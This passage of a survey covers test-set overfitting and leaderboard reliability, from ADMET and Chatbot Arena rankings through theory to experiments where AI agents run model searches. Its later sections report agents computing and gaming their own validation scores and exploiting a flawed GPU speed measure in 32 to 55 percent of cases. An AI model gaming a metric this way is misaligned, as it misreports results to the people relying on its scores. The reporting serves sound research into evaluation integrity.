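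The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 rankings of models that predict the ADMET properties of drugs. Nine are regression tasks. Each ranking has one fixed test set with a fifth of the molecules, and anyone can download its labels. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a model that combines many decision trees. For the honest version, they chose the input features and then the hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training molecules. For the test-tuned version, they made both choices using the test molecules.

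The test-tuned version placed in the top three on 10 of the 22 rankings, including five first places, while the honest version did so on two. The table compares them on six tasks, using dataset sizes from *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026).

| Property | Molecules, including test set | Metric | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
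|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 475 | ROC AUC | 0.860 | 0.942 | 16 | 2 |
| Breakdown by the enzyme CYP2D6 | 667 | AUPRC | 0.684 | 0.757 | 10 | 1 |
| Passage through intestinal cells | 906 | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.288 | 0.269 | 7 | 2 |
| Clearance by liver cells | 1,102 | Rank correlation | 0.335 | 0.441 | 16 | 6 |
| Solubility in fat | 4,200 | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.511 | 0.511 | 5 | 5 |
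| Blocking of the enzyme CYP3A4 | 12,328 | AUPRC | 0.875 | 0.883 | 9 | 5 |

AUPRC is a ranking measure similar to ROC AUC. The liver-injury test set has only about 95 molecules, and tuning on it moved the model up 14 places. On the three datasets with more than 12,000 molecules, tuning on the test set raised the score by at most 0.008. On four tasks, the test-tuned version scored slightly worse than the version tuned without the test set. This can happen because the two versions came from separate searches rather than one pool of candidates.

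Koleiev and colleagues also found that two real entries by the same developer had been tuned on test data, apparently by accident. The code divided the full dataset again before tuning, so some official test molecules ended up in the validation set. After the researchers corrected the split, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

These two cases don't show how common the problem is. The audit covered the ten models that held top-three places, and only three passed every check. Several of the others failed because their code was missing or wouldn't run, which isn't evidence of how their developers tuned them. Test-tuning also can't explain every high ranking. MapLight, a model that uses the same input features for every task, was in the top three on 17 rankings, more than the deliberately test-tuned model. Koleiev and several co-authors work for Receptor.AI,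 a company with its own drug-property models, but the code and data are public, so other researchers can check the comparison.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that users prefer one model to the other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. New prompts arrive all the time, so there is no fixed test set to overfit, but a developer can still test many variants and publish only the best.

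*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies tested many model variants privately. It identified 27 from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

In the study's simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the variants' average of 1,200. The study's summary gives a larger figure, about 100 points for 10 variants. The study also included a small test on the real site, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

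Arena, the organisation behind the site, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, which determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that the simulation mixed up real differences between variants with luck. A benchmark is meant to help developers find better variants, so only the part of a variant's lead that comes from luck is bias. In Arena's own simulation, this bias was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

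Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap. Chance would often produce a difference as large as the 17 points between them, but a developer can exploit such differences by publishing only the higher score. The margins in Singh and colleagues' test were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

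Arena's main defence is that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the bias fades. How quickly it fades depends on whether the earlier votes still count. Suppose a variant was chosen after 3,000 votes with a score that is 11 points too high. If those votes stay in the average, the score is still 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes and about one point too high after 30,000. Leaving out the votes that guided the choice would remove the bias at once. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every variant and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time per developer.

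Singh and colleagues also describe private testing as an unstated privilege for selected companies, while Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can take part if there is capacity. Both sides have a stake, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

New votes don't correct for models that developers train to suit Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't carry over to votes by people because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

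### ARC Prize's hundred private tasks

A test set with hidden labels can still be overfitted if the same examples supply both the feedback and the final result. ARC-AGI, a benchmark that François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids and their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for both the standings and the final ranking. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. They call this a significant risk of overfitting, because each score can reveal a little about the hidden tasks, but they don't measure any overfitting.

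In a separate ranking of systems that use commercial models, the organisers checked for overfitting by comparing each system's score on 400 public tasks with its score on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which are unpublished but pass through the servers of AI companies. They treated a result as overfit if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. One system scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. The rule is crude. Even if the two sets were equally hard, about 7% of systems with 50% accuracy would exceed the limit by chance. The sets probably also differed in difficulty, since later work on the benchmark found the public tasks generally easier than the private ones.

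ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the old tasks in 2025, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Under ARC Prize's rules for the 2025 competition, the standings showed semi-private scores, but private scores decided the winners, as on Kaggle. To make the sets comparable, the organisers tested the tasks on more than 400 people, then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sets (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). A large gap between a system's two scores is therefore harder to attribute to a difference in difficulty.

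The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries. NVIDIA reported a public score of 27.64% for its winning team, whose private score was 24.03%. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the 3.6-point drop could easily be luck. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public tasks used for tuning and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap also well within the range of chance. Separate hidden sets stop feedback from affecting the final score, but sets of this size are too small to reveal a few points of overfitting in one system.

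They also don't protect against a model that learned the style of the benchmark in training. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's correct colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. They believe that the public and private tasks are similar enough for training on public data to raise private scores, but they can't say by how much. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive environments, the organisers turned the public set into a demonstration that deliberately leaves out much of what the hidden environments test.

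## Why measured overfitting is smaller than the worst case

In the worst case, the error of a test score grows with the square root of the number of earlier scores researchers have used, and a test set can become useless once that number exceeds the number of test examples. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the models trained on popular benchmarks already outnumber the test examples. Yet most studies of large test sets have found overfitting of a few tenths of a point or none. The four main proposed explanations concern the similarity of models, the number of classes, the behaviour of researchers and the simplicity of successful designs. All four can be true, and Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several.

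### Similar models

Two models agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models, including AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets. The average pair agreed on 85% of the validation images, whereas models with the same accuracies would have agreed on 62% if their mistakes were independent. Networks from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 also agreed far more often than they would have by chance.

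When two models make many of the same mistakes, the difference between their test scores varies less by chance. Take two CIFAR-10 networks that both have a population accuracy of 96.8%, the average for the DARTS networks in Mania and colleagues' study. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 6.2% of images, and the difference between their scores on 10,000 images would have a standard deviation of √(0.062/10,000), or 0.25 points. The real networks disagreed on only 2.5% of images, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 points. Chance would then put one network at least 0.3 points ahead of the other on about 6% of test sets instead of 23%. Selecting the network with the highest score also inflates that score less, by a similar factor, so the best of 1,000 such networks has a score about as inflated as the best of 30 networks with independent mistakes.

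The usual guarantee for many models, the union bound, ignores this overlap and counts the same bad luck once for every model that shares it. Mania and colleagues start from one model and add only the extra risk from each of the others. If gᵢ is the test accuracy of model i minus its population accuracy, then for any t ≥ 0

P(some gᵢ ≥ ε) ≤ P(g₁ ≥ ε − t) + Σ P(gᵢ ≥ ε and gᵢ exceeds g₁ by more than t),

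where the sum runs over models 2 to k. A model that nearly always agrees with model 1 can hardly ever have a gap that is much larger, so each term in the sum is tiny.

Their main theorem applies this idea to groups of similar models. Suppose there are N reference models such that every candidate agrees, on at least a share η of examples, with a reference model that is at least as accurate and with one that is at most as accurate. If η is not too close to 1, then with probability 1 − δ each of the k candidates' scores differs from its population accuracy by at most the larger of √(2 ln(4N/δ)/n) and √(32(1 − η) ln(4k/δ)/n). The number of candidates, k, appears only in the second expression, where the factor 1 − η reduces its effect.

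The constants in this formula are too large for it to help on CIFAR-10. With one reference model, 97.5% agreement, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, it gives a margin of 3.0 points, wider than the 2.3 points from the ordinary union bound. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities numerically for ImageNet. They asked how many models with 75.6% accuracy a researcher could score on 50,000 images and still have every score within one point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models allows about four times as many.

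The number rises to about 100 million if we also assume that every model classifies certain easy images correctly and that the models make mistakes independently on the rest. At 75.6% accuracy and 85% agreement, about 65% of the images would have to be easy. In reality, all 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, at least 60 were right on 55.9%, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that it isn't exactly true, but argue that real models probably also share mistakes on the hard images, which would make the true number even higher. The fourfold improvement doesn't depend on this assumption.

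These counts apply only to models that researchers choose before seeing any scores, which is their main weakness. When each choice depends on earlier scores, the guarantee has to cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to, including models that nobody trained. If all of those models were similar enough, the error could grow with the fourth root of the number of scores instead of the square root. Nobody can measure the similarity of untrained models, but the DARTS networks show that an adaptive search can produce very similar candidates. Mania and colleagues also leave open why models are so similar and whether the same is true outside image classification.

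### Many classes

A wrong guess reveals the correct label when there are two classes, but rules out only one label when there are ten. The accuracy of random guessing also varies less with more classes, so it reveals less about the labels. On 10,000 images, its standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points with two equally common classes and 0.3 with ten.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows how much having more classes limits a deliberate attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels. With m classes, n test examples and k scores, the attacker's advantage over random guessing is at most about the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. While the first term is larger, the attacker needs about m/2 times as many scores to overfit by the same amount as with two classes.

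Their own fast attack fell short of this limit and seemed to need a number of scores that grows with the square of m. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found a fast attack that reaches the limit up to logarithmic factors. In its simplest form, the attacker submits class 1 for every example. If at least the expected share is right, the attacker submits the same answers again. Otherwise, the attacker switches every answer to class 2. With more submissions, the attacker divides the examples into groups and does this for each group. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10, the attack guarantees an expected advantage of at least 0.9 points with 500 scores.

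Having ten classes instead of two gives CIFAR-10 only modest protection. An attacker needs five times as many scores to reach the same overfitting, and with the same number of scores the overfitting is smaller by a factor of about 2.2. Once an attacker has more than about n/m scores, the k/n term dominates and the number of classes no longer matters much. This threshold is about 1,000 scores for CIFAR-10 and only about 50 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Researchers have obtained far more scores than that from both benchmarks.

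The assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the labels is also unrealistic. Feldman and colleagues dropped this assumption on ImageNet by giving their attack the predictions of a ResNet-50 with 75.1% accuracy. The table shows how much the attack raised the network's test accuracy after 5,200 scores.

| How the attack used the network's predictions | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its probabilities for all classes, on all images | 0.42 points |
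| Its probabilities, changing only the 10,000 images it was least sure about | 1.44 points |
| The same 10,000 images, choosing only between its two most likely classes | 3.0 points |

The attack gained most when the network narrowed 1,000 classes down to two. A researcher with a good model is in a similar position, since most of the remaining uncertainty is about a few plausible labels for the hard images. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n in their formula as the number of hard examples and m as the number of plausible labels for each. A good model reduces both, which makes overfitting easier. But even their best attack needed thousands of scores to gain three points, and they doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do anything like it by accident.

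Arora and Zhang consider the theory's relevance to real datasets unclear because it relies on an artificial distribution of labels. Having many classes also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Roelofs and colleagues found similar results in Kaggle competitions that used ROC AUC, a metric normally used for two classes. Their evidence from those competitions was weaker, however.

### Cautious researchers

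The worst case requires someone who remembers every score and combines them in the most harmful way. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, modelled researchers who use scores less efficiently. These researchers update a state of knowledge after each score and use it to choose the next model. The guarantees against overfitting improve when scores can affect this state only to a limited degree.

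Zrnic and Hardt call researchers progressive if they give more weight to recent results. Each new step multiplies the influence of every earlier score by a factor λ. If λ is 0.5, a score has less than a thousandth of its original influence after ten steps. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that the researcher's state of knowledge has limited precision, because people remember only a few digits and computers store finitely many. Old scores therefore eventually have no effect, and the researcher's choices depend only on about the last K scores. The error after t scores on n examples then grows like √(K log t / n) instead of √(t/n). Apart from constants and the effect of the precision, K is log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ), which is 1 for λ = 0.5, 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99.

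A conservative researcher, by contrast, gives each new score less weight than the last, like someone who forms an opinion early and rarely changes it. Gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate behaves the same way. The guarantee for conservative researchers also barely depends on the number of scores, but it requires the organiser to add noise to each score. Public benchmarks release exact accuracies, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

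Zrnic and Hardt identify two limits to their results. A researcher who can see only the last few models and their scores may overfit as much as one who sees the full record, since each new model can carry information about older results. Without the assumption of limited precision, progressive researchers and those who give less attention to each successive score can also overfit as much as any other researcher, however quickly their attention fades.

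Arora and Zhang call the short-memory idea interesting but apparently untestable, and add that it gives no advice on avoiding or detecting overfitting. Their own work contains some evidence against it. The later networks ResNet and DenseNet use procedures from AlexNet for distorting training images and for testing, so information from 2012 still influenced models years later.

Researchers may also limit overfitting by responding only to clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does on a leaderboard. Hardt notes that hyperparameter tuning and stopping training at the best checkpoint can fit the same pattern. This explanation applies best to benchmarks with a single score, since a model can clearly improve on one of several criteria even when it is worse on the others. It also assumes that researchers ignore small gains, whereas a search program that always keeps the highest-scoring model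 will switch models when a new one classifies just one more image correctly.

### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang use the length of a finished model's description to bound how much information the model could contain about the test set. A description of b bits can specify at most 2ᵇ models. If the reader interprets it without any knowledge of the test set, the union bound covers all those models at once. With high probability, the gap between the model's test error and its true error is then at most a small constant times √(b/n), where n is the number of test examples. This bound doesn't depend on how many models the researchers tried.

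Arora and Zhang measure the length of a message that contains only what a reader would need to reproduce the result. The reader has the training data and trains a new network from random starting weights, so the message only has to describe the architecture and a training procedure that works for most random seeds. Listing the network's millions of weights would make the message far too long to give a useful bound.

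The length also depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set was created, but nothing since. They name their method after Rip van Winkle, a story character who sleeps for many years. For ImageNet, the expert falls asleep in 2012. "Train with momentum 0.9" needs no explanation because momentum was already well known. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular partly because it raised ImageNet scores, so the message has to define it.

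They applied the method to ResNet-152, whose top-5 error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 4.49%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses.

1. They wrote a short description of batch normalization, the architecture, the treatment of the images, the training settings and the testing procedure.
2. They turned each formula into a diagram and counted the bits needed to specify it. Batch normalization has 12 nodes and 12 arrows. The arrows take 60 bits and the meanings of the nodes 33, which they round to about 100 in total. The sequence of layers from input to output takes 86 bits.
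3. They counted English text at one bit per character, based on estimates of how far ordinary English can be compressed. The whole description came to 426 bits.
4. They added about 17 bits to allow for messages of different lengths and for 95% confidence, then calculated the largest true error consistent with the test score.

The formula is

p = test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (b + 17) / n),

where p is the upper limit on the true error. It appears on both sides because the size of the sampling error depends on the true error. For b = 426 and n = 50,000, the solution is 7.39%, or 2.9 points above the test error.

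Other reasonable ways of counting give longer messages. The count of 426 bits is for an expert who already knows AlexNet's training recipe. AlexNet's developers designed it on the 2010 contest data, and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began, so the recipe may not depend on the 2012 data. Arora and Zhang also tried counting English at ten bits per word, as if the message used a fixed vocabulary of 875 words.

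| How they counted English | Expert knows AlexNet's recipe? | ResNet-152: bits and error limit | DenseNet-264: bits and error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | Yes | 426 bits, 7.39% | 362 bits, 8.08% |
| 10 bits per word | Yes | 556 bits, 7.89% | 454 bits, 8.47% |
| 1 bit per character | No | 729 bits, 8.49% | 741 bits, 9.55% |
| 10 bits per word | No | 1,032 bits, 9.49% | 980 bits, 10.35% |

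DenseNet-264's test error is 5.29%. The longest message for ResNet-152 is more than twice the length of the shortest, but the limit rises only from 7.39% to 9.49%.

This way of counting also shows why a long automated search need not cause much overfitting. Identifying one of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201 takes 14 bits, and so does identifying one of 10,000 random seeds. Adding these 28 bits to the ResNet-152 message would raise the limit only from 7.39% to about 7.5%. The reader would also need a description of the search space, and an irregular architecture from a larger space would take more bits to describe than the repeated blocks of a ResNet.

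The limits are still much larger than the overfitting measured in other studies. For a CIFAR-10 network with a 5% test error and the same 426-bit message, the formula guarantees only that the true error is below about 13.5%, because the test set is smaller. This shows that the test score is informative, but it doesn't rule out several points of overfitting. Arora and Zhang also couldn't check whether a reader could rebuild the network from the message, since a human expert can't forget everything learned after 2012. AI agents make it possible to test the idea directly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used them in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to argue that successful machine learning strategies are generally simple to describe.

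### A test that uses only the old images

All four explanations assume that overfitting is small. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) proposes a way to check this assumption for a single model without collecting new images. The test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In one case, the VGG16 network correctly classified an image of a weighing machine, but classified it as a toaster after the image was shifted five pixels in each direction.

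1. For each test image that the model classifies correctly, try shifting it by up to five pixels in each direction. If any shifted copy fools the model, replace the image with the copy on which the model is most confidently wrong. Leave the images that the model already gets wrong unchanged.
2. Count each mistake as 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of neighbouring images that step 1 would have replaced with that same picture. If three neighbours lead to a picture, there are four ways to reach it, and each counts as a quarter of a mistake.
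3. Compare the weighted error rate with the ordinary one.

The weights compensate for the deliberate search for mistakes, so the two rates should be equal on average if the model does not depend on the test images. If the model has overfitted them, the ordinary error rate is too low. The weighted rate should be less affected, because it includes shifted images that played no part in choosing the model. A large difference between the rates is therefore evidence of overfitting.

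As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to VGG16 and the 1.27 million ImageNet images used to train it, and it detected the dependence with 99.9994% confidence. On the ImageNet test images, the p-value was 0.96, which is no evidence of overfitting. They also averaged results over 120 training runs of a ResNet-50, to reduce the effect of any single random seed, and got a p-value of 1.

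These results are weak evidence that overfitting is absent. When Werpachowski and colleagues ran their test on only about as many training images as there are test images, it failed to detect even overfitting to the training set, which is normally much greater than overfitting to a test set, and they acknowledge that the test may be too weak. They also suggest that, until recently, ImageNet models were too expensive for researchers to try many architectures, and that limits on computing power often drove the designs, which would leave less opportunity for overfitting. The test can't settle the question for CIFAR-10 because it relies on a shifted photograph being as likely to occur as the original, and CIFAR-10's images are mostly centred on the object, so shifted versions would be less typical.

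### Rankings and newer benchmarks

Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) treats the survival of old benchmarks as still needing a scientific explanation. In an essay introducing the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly produce reliable rankings, while accuracy figures change from one dataset to another. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

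Model rankings stay stable partly because the models are similar, so an easy test set raises all their scores together. Tuning on the test set can also raise all the scores, so a stable ranking doesn't show that each published accuracy is correct.

Hardt thinks the field "got away with it mostly by sheer luck", and doubts that language model benchmarks will be as dependable. Many of these benchmarks combine scores on different tasks, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the ranking of the best models. Language models are also trained on huge collections of web pages, so nobody can be sure which test questions a model has already seen. The bounds in this section don't cover that problem, since they assume the test set influences a model only through the scores researchers see.

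## Experiments in which AI agents run the search

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can write files, run programs and react to the results. Researchers now let such agents run whole model searches, some lasting several days. An agent may read hundreds of validation scores in one search and, unlike a hyperparameter search, it can rewrite the code that computes the score.

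### How an agent searches

In the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, the agent starts with a simple training script and repeats five steps.

1. Read the log of earlier attempts and decide what to try next.
2. Edit the training script, for example by changing the architecture or the learning rate.
3. Train the model and submit it for a validation score.
4. Record the result and the reasoning behind it.
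5. Keep the edit if the score improved, and undo it otherwise.

The instructions forbid the agent to stop early or ask a person for help, and some searches ran for several hundred rounds.

This loop always builds on the best candidate so far, but other agents keep several candidates to work from. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes all of them as searches over a growing graph of complete scripts. AIDE, a widely used agent, writes several independent drafts, then keeps improving the one with the best score and repairs scripts that crash. Other agents choose the next script with an evolutionary algorithm or with Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to weaker scripts in case they lead to better ones.

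Like Bayesian optimization and unlike random search, an agent bases its proposals on earlier scores, but it has more freedom. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) notes that older automated searches work in a space fixed in advance and leave proposing, scoring and selecting to separate components. An agent may do all three jobs, and it often writes the code that splits the data and calculates the validation score, so a mistake in that code can make a bad model look good. Its language model was also trained on a large part of the web, which may include a benchmark's labels or the winning solutions.

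### Choosing the final submission on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets a competition's description and data, usually works for 24 hours, and submits predictions for test examples whose labels it can't see. The benchmark then ranks the result against the human leaderboard. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal.

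Toledo and colleagues ran agents on 22 of the easier competitions. Each agent guided its search by the average score from five-fold cross-validation, then submitted the script with the best average. The strongest agent raised the medal rate from 39.6%, the previous best result, to 47.7%. The researchers calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher, depending on the search algorithm, if each search had submitted the script with the best test score. The loss from choosing the wrong script was therefore at least as large as the gain from the better agent design.

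Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting. Because it is a test-tuning gain, part of it is luck, and no selection rule that works without the test scores could recover the full 9 to 13 points. The gain is also measured in medals, which exaggerate small differences because a tiny change in score can move a submission across the bronze threshold.

The validation scores in these searches were also hard to compare. Each script calculated its own score, and a second language model extracted it from the script's output. Two scripts could therefore have different scores because they split the data differently or because one had a bug.

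### Scores that agents calculate themselves

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two causes for the gap: agents report their own scores and can game them, and the search uses the same validation set to guide its steps and make the final choice. It adds that bugs, misread outputs and lucky data splits also corrupt the scores. In one case, a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores regardless of the split, so the search could make no further progress.

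Even rare bugs matter in a long search, because the search selects for high scores. If one script in 50 has a bug that inflates its score by more than any real improvement could, a search through 100 scripts has an 87% chance of including at least one such script (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The search will then keep a buggy script as its best so far and build on it.

To remove both causes, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the agents. They split the labelled data once, before any search began, and used the same split for every candidate and run.

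| Part of the labelled data | Share | What the agent sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Examples and labels | Training candidates |
| Search set | 10% | Only the score of each candidate | Guiding the search |
| Selection set | 10% | Nothing | Choosing the final submission |

A separate program scores each candidate. The researchers tested this setup on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with eight agents in parallel, each on its own GPU, for 72 hours. They measured the percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that a submission beats. For comparison, they ran the same system with agents that chose their own data splits and reported their own scores.

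| Time | Agents report their own scores | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

The standard errors of the ranks are between 3.4 and 4.3 points. The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. Two more days of searching gained nothing with self-reported scores, but the search kept improving with the fixed evaluation, even though it trained on 20% less data and never retrained the winner on all the data.

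The experiment supports noisy evaluation much more than overfitting as the cause. Choosing the final submission on the search set, which had guided every step, worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched selection set. Performance on the test data also kept rising, whereas it should have fallen if the agents had been overfitting the search set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline in earlier studies to noisy evaluation, but warn that overfitting could still appear when agents get more compute. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points, part of which is luck on the test set.

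The comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show whether the hidden labels, the common split or the external scoring mattered most. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for every candidate, rather than using a common one, can improve a hyperparameter search. But their search scored every candidate by the same procedure, so the differences between splits were random and tended to cancel out. Agents each invent their own procedure, and a procedure that leaks information about the answers into training gives scores that are too high every time.

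### Gaps in day-long searches

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured how the gap depends on the way a search is organised. The agents all used the language model GLM 5.2 and had 24 hours and one GPU on 29 MLE-bench competitions. In four of the five designs, the agent worked in separate sessions of up to six hours, each producing one submission. In the fifth, it worked in a single 24-hour session and could produce any number of submissions. The agents reported their own validation scores in every design.

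| How the search worked | Rank of the submission with the best validation score | Rank of the submission with the best test score | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Each session continues from the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Each session continues from the best one | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Sessions balance the best against the less explored | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
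| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

The best submission from the independent sessions was about as good as the long session's, but validation scores were much worse at identifying it. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that this is because each independent session designs its own validation split, while a long session scores all its attempts in the same way. Similarity among the long session's attempts could also contribute. Attempts that build on one another probably make many of the same mistakes, and Mania and colleagues showed that shared mistakes make it less likely that a candidate scores best by luck.

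Running more sessions at once had a similar effect. On 14 competitions, three parallel long sessions raised the rank of the best submission by 2.5 points compared with one session, but raised the rank of the chosen submission by only 1.3. When the agents in the three sessions could message one another, the chosen submission ranked almost 10 points below the best.

The researchers then tried to shrink the gap for independent sessions, this time with 12 hours per search.

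| Change | Rank of the chosen submission | Rank of the best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions about validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation labels and a fixed split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A first session sets up a validation split that the others share | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared split gave the smallest gap and the worst submissions, probably in part because all the later sessions started from the same simple solution. A small gap is therefore a poor goal in itself, since a search that finds no good solutions can also have one. The chosen submissions all rank within 2.5 points of each other and their confidence intervals overlap, so none of the changes clearly helped.

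The hidden labels did surprisingly little here, given that a similar change gained Hambardzumyan and colleagues 15 points or more. This may be because they ran an evolutionary search, in which a falsely high score also misleads every later step, while in an independent session it can affect only the final choice. The two studies also used different language models, and the newer model may make fewer mistakes when writing evaluation code. Neither study tested these explanations.

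Results on research tasks outside Kaggle fall in the same range. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 tasks, such as making image models more robust, with 100 steps per search and three searches per task. The benchmark's software hid the test data from the agents and used it only to score the final choice. For each search, the researchers compared the improvement over the starting model on validation data with that on test data, both as a share of the metric's full range. Each agent's average difference was between 0.025 and 0.045, or 2.5 to 4.5 points if the metric is accuracy. The average test improvement was 0.13 to 0.19. But the researchers averaged absolute differences, which count validation results that are too low by chance as well as those that are too high, so part of the difference would remain even without any selection. The simplest agent, which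 builds only on its best candidate, had an average difference of 0.033, in the middle of the range.

### Searching for a better research agent

An agent can also rewrite the code of another agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system called AIDE² that does this with two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent works on a set of tasks and sees public scores. In the outer search, a stronger model rewrites that agent's code, and the system keeps the new version only if its solutions do better on private data. The inner agent never sees the private scores, but they are a validation set for the outer search, which uses them for every choice.

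Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. The final agent did at least as well on all four as an agent that engineers had developed over two years, which means much of the improvement was real. On two of the four, however, an agent from about halfway through the run did better than the final one. Overtuning would produce this pattern, although the researchers attribute it to the variety of tasks in the selection set.

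They warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search, because all later rewrites build on any rewrite accepted by mistake. The final agent had acquired a rule to guard against this kind of luck in its own searches, which lowered each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty was too small to change the candidates' ranking, so it never affected a choice.

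The agents also became less likely to exploit a flawed measure. In a separate test, they wrote code for graphics processors and saw only how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into real training programs to check whether it still gave a speedup. The starting agent exploited the visible measure in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent did so in 32%. The difference is about two standard errors, and it isn't clear which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is an instruction reminding the model that its score will be based on hidden data.

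### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

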